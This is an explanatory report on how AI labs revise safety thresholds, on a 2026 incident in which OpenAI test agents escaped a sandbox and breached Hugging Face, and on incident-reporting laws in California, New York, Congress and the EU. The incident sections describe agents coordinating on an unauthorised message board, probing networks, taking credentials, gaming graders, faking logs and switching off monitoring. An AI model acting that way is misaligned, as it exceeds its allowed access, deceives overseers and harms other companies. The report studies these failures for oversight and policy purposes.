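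The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards in time. The new policy turns such standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the world could become less safe if one careful company stopped while less careful ones continued, but acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all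 its close competitors can show strong safeguards and it cannot.

The rewrite also came two weeks after Anthropic had described how hard it was to rule out the automation of entry-level research. The current policy keeps the duty that the old threshold triggered, to analyse the risk of sabotage, in the Risk Reports, but it replaces the entry-level threshold with a higher one. To meet it, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly be the cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

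The July 2026 revision affects an ongoing dispute about when the threshold is crossed. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but the rate of progress would otherwise have halved because new ideas are getting harder to find. The rate of progress is then unchanged, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it expects such a trend to continue and not to accelerate. In November, Mowshowitz objected to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. He cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. Both sides could be right about the numbers, since doubling research speed need not double the rate of progress. They disagree about whether faster research or faster progress should cause alarm.

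In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worries that the May wording of the weapons threshold covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. The November judgment on Mythos 5.2 therefore applied a different test from the one in force in April, so "not crossed" has a slightly different meaning in the two periods.

OpenAI has revised its framework in similar ways. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and said it would address persuasion risks through its usage rules and its principles for model behaviour. It had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, the highest rating its earlier framework allowed for release. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change.

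A lab can also relax a safeguard without changing the threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the blocked requests had come from students and doctors, the change reduced safety very little. Settling this requires knowing how many of the newly allowed requests are dangerous.

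### The case for thresholds, and for changing them

Anthropic says that one success of its policy was the pressure it put on the company's own staff. A public goal with a deadline gives a safety team grounds to ask for engineers whom other projects also want. GovAI adds that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks also give critics published commitments to hold a company to. For example, it was possible to list six relaxations of Anthropic's rules only because the rules were public.

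Labs also have a fair argument for revising thresholds. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew how to test for the dangers, so some were bound to be set at the wrong level. Mowshowitz grants that if companies could never relax a rule, they would avoid strict ones. But he expects labs to change or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and he wants changes made with a release pending to require much stronger justification. He would rather see a company honour a threshold that now looks mistaken and accept the consequences. He also expects labs to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't, and thinks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have so far mostly been good. This means trusting the people at the labs more than the written policies. His earlier post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling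 Policy v3* drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's freedom to rewrite its policy at any time.

### Arguments in place of fixed tests

As labs have moved away from preset tests, they have relied more on safety cases, the structured arguments that UL 4600 requires for automated cars. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked its staff to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold instead of running a fixed list of tests. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving visible traces.

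Setting out an argument in this way helps readers find its weak points and gives them much more to dispute than a bare verdict of "low risk" would. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of the later claims would fail if the first were false. He accepts the first claim for now, but rejects the claim that the company has considered enough kinds of threat.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider most safety cases for frontier models too narrow. British nuclear engineers adopted safety cases in 1965. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from early design until its owner retires it, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers have found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the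 argument. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", which means writing a safety case to confirm a decision already made.

Anthropic's August report partly addresses this criticism because it also covers mistakes made during development. According to Mowshowitz, these include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A document written only to approve a release would probably have left them out.

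### Can a lab follow its rules and still drift?

Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens inside those processes. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had designed flight software to push the aircraft's nose down only in rare conditions. It later gave the software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, and each time an assessment found the change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI labs, which write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean.

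The paper's method is seriously limited because all three of its cases involve major accidents. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, as they do after disasters. This excludes an unknown number of organisations that worked under the same pressures and revised their rules as often but never had a major accident. The paper also has little direct evidence from inside labs. It cites public statements by researchers who resigned, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff. Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun" and that everything they cite could also be a sign of labs learning from experience.

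They do propose a way to tell learning from the normalization of deviance. If labs are learning, they expect changes to the frameworks to follow new safety information. If labs are normalizing deviance, they expect changes to follow competitive events such as a rival's launch, rules to become more permissive, and provisions about competitors to become more entrenched. The revisions so far partly fit the second pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added provisions about what rivals do, and most of the changes in the table made the rules more permissive. However, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for only one of the six.

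Comparing thresholds that a lab's models were close to with thresholds they were far from would help show whether the lab loosens thresholds because it has learned more or because it has normalized a deviation. If staff loosened the close ones much more often, despite having equally good evidence about both kinds, learning would be a poor explanation. The lab's stated reasons cannot settle the question, because people who normalize a deviation sincerely believe their reasons. Timing cannot settle it either, because labs tend to revise a threshold when their models approach it, which is when pressure to release is greatest but also when staff first learn how well the threshold works.

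The known evidence on recent decisions is mixed. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because of its own tests, and in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. These decisions suggest that neither company explains away every warning.

The same Risk Report also discloses that for eleven months Anthropic let contractors use its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such filters are among the safeguards that Anthropic's policy promises for models above the lower weapons threshold. If staff knew the filters were off and came to regard that as normal, the episode is the kind of inside evidence that Barkett and colleagues lack.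 If nobody noticed, monitoring failed, and revising a threshold would not have prevented the lapse. Anthropic published the number of chats, which shows the extent of the exposure, but judging the harm would also require knowing how many of those chats sought dangerous help.

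## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: early signals and how they were classified

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had been noticing signs of trouble since late May. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how staff classified and responded to each sign before anyone understood what was happening.

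### Four signals in eight weeks

Most of the signals came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI also switched off several safeguards that protect its commercial products so it could measure the models' full ability.

The earliest signal came around 26 May, while new research models were still in training. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working alone left notes for one another. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report gives no category for this observation and mentions no incident opened in response. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board.

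On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries a series of network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, in effect treating the sweep as a by-product of a legitimate test.

Their reading was understandable, since a test of hacking ability will naturally set off security alarms. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was instructed to attack its target through one specified flaw. Sweeping OpenAI's research network was not part of the task. OpenAI does not say whom the responders told, but their discovery of the message board did not reach the leaders either.

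Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service that hosted the board, and the service stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and staff opened a security incident. They found someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had identified and built a new copy of the service. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's developer, and on 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed.

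The repair was prompt by the standards of a security incident, but the leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. They fixed the software and restarted tests of the models that had broken it. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. NASA managers had likewise closed the 1983 foam anomaly after technicians repaired only the tiles.

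Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). At that point OpenAI was treating the event as another company's security breach.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face intrusion came on 19 July and concerned unusual use of internal credentials. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, and California later ruled that the event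 was not reportable.

The technical report ends with a table of key events from April onward. The table includes the security incident of 5 July and the alert of 19 July, but omits the team's observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, the two signals that nobody had treated as an incident. OpenAI was not concealing them, since it describes both elsewhere in the report, but anyone who used the table as a log would conclude that staff noticed nothing before the outage.

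Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely concedes this. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should have" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Failures that staff already expected

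OpenAI's staff were used to seeing models cheat through reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known example from about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI describes reward hacking as present "in all current frontier LLMs" (large language models).

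Most cases of reward hacking are mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Some are hard to call failures, because users often want an agent to find a shortcut. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, and that it aims to make hacks less frequent and to detect those that remain. Reward hacking is therefore a failure that OpenAI tolerates while working to reduce it, much as Google does with small outages.

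Familiarity may have made the early signals look less urgent. Researchers often see agents search the internet for answers they should work out themselves. Several researchers told METR that these models had generally tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Some people at OpenAI therefore recognised a pattern, though METR does not say when, or whether they told the security staff.

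OpenAI also ran tests that contained tasks its models could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may be very hard, but the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI says its training runs are too large for it to ensure that every problem has a proper solution, and the same seems to have been true of this test.

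An unsolved task looks harmless in a table of results, because it lowers every model's score by the same amount. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Per task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. To measure exposure, the company would therefore have needed to count the hours agents spent on unsolved tasks, since the number of tests alone is a poor measure of how much opportunity they had to look for a workaround.

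The scores could not show any of this, because agents received no credit whether they reported that a task was impossible or spent days trying to cheat. METR found that OpenAI's automatic grader did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, and could have earned full marks by submitting them. They held back because they wrongly believed the grader would read their working. If they had known it would not, the cheating would have appeared in the results as an unusually good score.

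### A flat total with a growing severe part

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the main model involved, an unreleased research model that METR believes accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate of such communication had stayed roughly constant throughout the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

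The following invented figures show how both findings can be true. Suppose OpenAI had checked a million task attempts early in training and another million late in training.

| Unauthorised communication per million attempts | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cases | 990 | 920 |
| Serious cases | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total if one serious case counts as 100 minor ones | 1,990 | 8,920 |

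A chart of the plain total would be flat, and a manager could reasonably conclude that a known problem was under control, even though serious cases would have become eight times as common. The weighted total in the last row rises about four and a half times, but the size of that rise depends on the weight somebody chooses. Reporting serious cases on their own line avoids that choice.

OpenAI found that the rate at which agents probed the systems around them, beyond the limits of their tasks, rose during a training run. Anyone tracking probing during training would have seen a warning that didn't appear in the communication totals. Some of the probing also earned the model a reward, which made the model more likely to probe again.

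The comparison has limits. OpenAI improved its detection method knowing what had happened in July, and it could decide which kinds of communication were serious because it had seen where they led. In May, staff would have had to make that judgment without that knowledge. OpenAI also plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they were still a small share of the total when training ended. Small numbers can be hard to distinguish from noise, as the nuclear regulator's analysts found with generator failures.

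### Escalation by severity

OpenAI plans to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. OpenAI's examples of behaviour to escalate are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security controls. Under these triggers, the team that saw forbidden internet access and an improvised message board in late May would have had to report both, whether or not it thought they were important.

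The plan also covers who must respond and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Both decisions mattered in the summer, when on-call staff let the June run continue and OpenAI resumed testing in July without the relevant leaders knowing about the board.

For the most severe alerts, an automatic monitor pages OpenAI's security engineers and researchers at any hour. They are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Barkett and colleagues list pressure to put the burden of proof on those who want to stop as one of the mechanisms by which organisations normalize deviance.

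The rule will work only if staff or the monitor rank an alert as severe. They could still put a port sweep during a hacking test in a lower category, where the 30-minute limit does not apply. Also, if false alarms force responders to pause dozens of tests, they may become quicker to decide that an alert is false. Uber faced a similar trade-off with its braking delay.

Wider monitoring may help more than the categories do. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that the models broke out of. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in an evaluation. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging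 Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tuned the system on the behaviour seen in this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would work in an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI also wants to reduce the models' incentive to cheat. It is expanding the use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. The share of the 198 unsolved tasks on which an agent stopped and said so would then measure good behaviour. Previously, all 198 counted as wrong answers.

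### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that around 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack. The attack could count as one incident or 700, depending on the counting rule, as with the single report on about 1,400 alleged robot injuries.

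The investigators could not read that much in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR describes several mistakes by Sol and says the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

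The agreed scope is a bigger limitation for studying the early signals. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the observation in late May and the alert of 19 July. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, all about the models and the test. The scope excluded OpenAI's own response, the safeguards, how the behaviour had developed in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The public account of what staff noticed, and whom they told, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

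The Rogers Commission could ask a Thiokol engineer why he had recommended closing the seal problem, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask staff why they had let the June run continue.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. It also says its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the staff stand by their findings.

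Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent. The original plan gave the investigators two days with about 285 transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied far more data when they pointed out gaps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still shares part of the objection and, according to Jackson and Ford, thinks nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer such access.

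### Staff warnings and three dismissals

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) quotes a further passage in which the employees say that OpenAI added no security measures as a result. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

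The emails are important because they concerned the monitoring gap that OpenAI later identified. OpenAI found that its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on the evaluations in question, and that they would have been effective. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks OpenAI should replace its management. However, the emails do not show that anyone foresaw an attack on another company, and most large organisations receive more safety warnings than they can act on. The executives' reason also fits only part of the case, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers but never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

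David Robinson described a similar culture in an article for *The Atlantic* after leaving OpenAI, which The Beijing News summarises in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Robinson had helped draft the company's risk framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary, and that AI labs should adopt layers of protection like those in aviation or nuclear power. His position gave him a good view of the process, but he is not a typical member of staff, like the departing researchers whom Barkett and colleagues cite.

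In October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the violations.

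Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the researchers regard the stated reasons as pretexts and fear OpenAI may go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI says it has not abandoned the commitment.

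Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide between them. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing legitimate safety work. The researchers also fear that their dismissal will discourage colleagues from speaking openly, which could happen whichever side is right. An engineer who sees something odd in a test will judge the risk of reporting it by what they believe happened to the three. METR relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers for its investigation and praised them for being forthcoming, but people may be more guarded in the next one.

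### Normalization or novelty?

OpenAI explains the weak response by saying that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". This is plausible, because security staff look for intruders and alignment researchers look for models that cheat, and here the intruder was a cheating model. OpenAI had a procedure for repairing a flaw in a shared service, but none for dealing with a group of agents that had begun to cooperate without permission. The company describes the incident as the first known case of its kind.

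The ability to carry out such an attack was less of a surprise. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and test results had already led Epoch AI, the research group he writes for, to expect it of leading models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. A developer could still know that models were capable of this without expecting it to happen in its own test that week.

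Novelty explains the events of late May better than those of July. By 5 July, one team had seen the message board in training and a group of responders had seen it during a test, so the behaviour was new only to the leaders who had not heard about it. People also usually mention things they have never seen before. The muted reaction suggests that each sign resembled something familiar, such as a model looking for a shortcut, a noisy hacking test or a software flaw.

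That supports an explanation based on normalization, but the case differs from the Shuttle's. NASA's engineers examined the same damage for years, and each time they formally widened the limits of what they would accept. At OpenAI the signals came within eight weeks and reached different people, and there is no sign that anyone reviewed the message board and declared it acceptable. The failure to connect the signals looks more like another mechanism that Barkett and colleagues describe, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from people with the power to act. Normalization fits the background better, because OpenAI had long lived with reward hacking and unsolvable tasks and had good reasons to regard most instances as minor.

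The team's written records from late May could settle much of the disagreement. If team members described the board as strange and did not know whom to tell, OpenAI's explanation is largely right. If they dismissed it as another case of reward hacking, they had normalized the behaviour a month before the first alert.

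## Which AI failures the law requires to be reported

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack voluntarily. California has required developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but state officials decided that the attack was not one. Most parts of the law's definition cover an event only if it has caused harm. A developer can therefore see a known failure become more common without having to report it to the state.

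### California's critical safety incidents

Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, has four clauses defining a critical safety incident:

| Clause | Event | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
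| Weights | Someone without permission accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | None |

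A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It need not include how often the same failure had happened before or how heavily the company was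 using the model, so no one could calculate a failure rate even from several reports of the same fault.

Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Staff must review developers' reports and may review the public's. All the reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures.

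One other requirement in SB 53 might reveal a failure before it hurts anyone. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. But companies write these summaries themselves, and a risk assessment can leave out individual events.

Early drafts of the bill covered more. The bill aimed to implement the recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written two days before the legislative session ended, lists the concessions that lawmakers made to the bill's opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical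 safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers also broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 deaths, from more than 100 in an earlier analysis by the committee.

### The Hugging Face attack, clause by clause

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every security breach to the state. Neither statement explains which clauses the office considered or why the attack did not meet them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had analyzed the definition in July, soon after the news broke, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

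Neither the weights clause nor the loss-of-control clause applies, because nobody died or was injured. Most people would probably agree that OpenAI had lost control of agents that broke into another company. Under SB 53, that loss of control could have lasted for months and spread to many more companies without becoming reportable.

The catastrophe clause does not apply because the damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios reported that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service.

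The remaining clause, on deception, requires no harm but has three other conditions. First, the model must have deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this condition was met, because an agent that uses every available means to solve a task may not be hiding anything. Later evidence made deception more likely. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published its findings after the August hearing, so Snow's statement could not have taken the published version into account.

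The clause also exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exemption applies only to the deception clause, and only to tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. For example, a developer that instructs a model to hide from its monitors, to see whether it can, should not have to report that the model succeeded. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exemption, reading SB 53 as excluding the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. As Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing suggests that its designers planned for an attack on a real company, so the exemption probably does not apply.

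The remaining condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet, is that the behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did limited financial damage and injured nobody, which is far short of 50 deaths. Autonomous hacking makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in model capabilities. If any increase in risk were enough, the release of a more capable model might satisfy the condition.

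There is a reasonable argument against the state's conclusion, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control as two of the three routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. The conclusion is defensible, but it rests on a judgement about future disasters that the developer makes first. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell anyone about events it considered and decided not to report.

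A later disclosure fits the deception clause better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations wouldn't apply. Someone would still have to decide whether the agents were deceptive and how much they had raised the risk of catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

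### The lawsuit and the governor's proposals

On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua, his complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

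No court has tested these figures yet, and part of the gap could come from counting related events together. Still, the same year of testing might produce 80 incidents in an investigator's file, 27 in public, and none in the first yearly summary from Cal OES. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Under such a narrow definition, a company may file nothing whether it complies with the law or ignores it.

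Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI had also opposed that bill but now wants a stricter law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made the request in August, two days before publishing its technical report.

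On 18 September, California governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to develop safety rules for AI (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's laws and explore how the state could have a dangerous model shut down. He told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and one on a state register of AI auditors.

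The resulting proposals came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them as baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, power to order an emergency shutdown, and expanded incident reporting. It does not list the additional events that would become reportable. Independent testing may matter as much as the wording of the reporting rules, since an outside tester could record a failure that the developer had decided not to report.

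Most of these recommendations would need legislation. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives advice on running California's existing law. It defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. The report recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and counts triage, the sorting of that information, among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Triage matters more if the definition of a reportable incident widens, because an office that receives hundreds of reports of agents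 leaving their sandboxes needs some way to notice that the latest ten are worse than the rest.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York began with a broader definition but later dropped it. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered several kinds of event if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. It did not require that anyone be hurt or that the model deceive anyone. The language closely followed California's vetoed SB 1047. Someone would still have had to decide whether the Hugging Face attack was evidence of increased risk, but the attack would easily have met the other conditions.

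Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, so that the two states would have a common standard. The legislature made the changes in early 2026. The act keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically.

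A shared definition helps companies that would otherwise have to classify each event under three definitions. But California had narrowed its definition to satisfy opponents of one bill, and New York and Illinois then adopted it, so an event that falls outside the definition in California now falls outside it in all three states.

Congress is considering several proposals but has not passed a law. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes two bills that members of both parties introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The FRONTIER Act has since been revised and is now one of three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, along with the MONITOR Act and a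 discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The government would probably learn of more failures under any of the three proposals, mainly because its evaluators would be looking for them. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would place evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the improvised message board from the team that found it, whether or not the board met any definition of an incident. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a wider definition of an incident in California would still apply.

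### The EU's serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
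- serious harm to property or the environment

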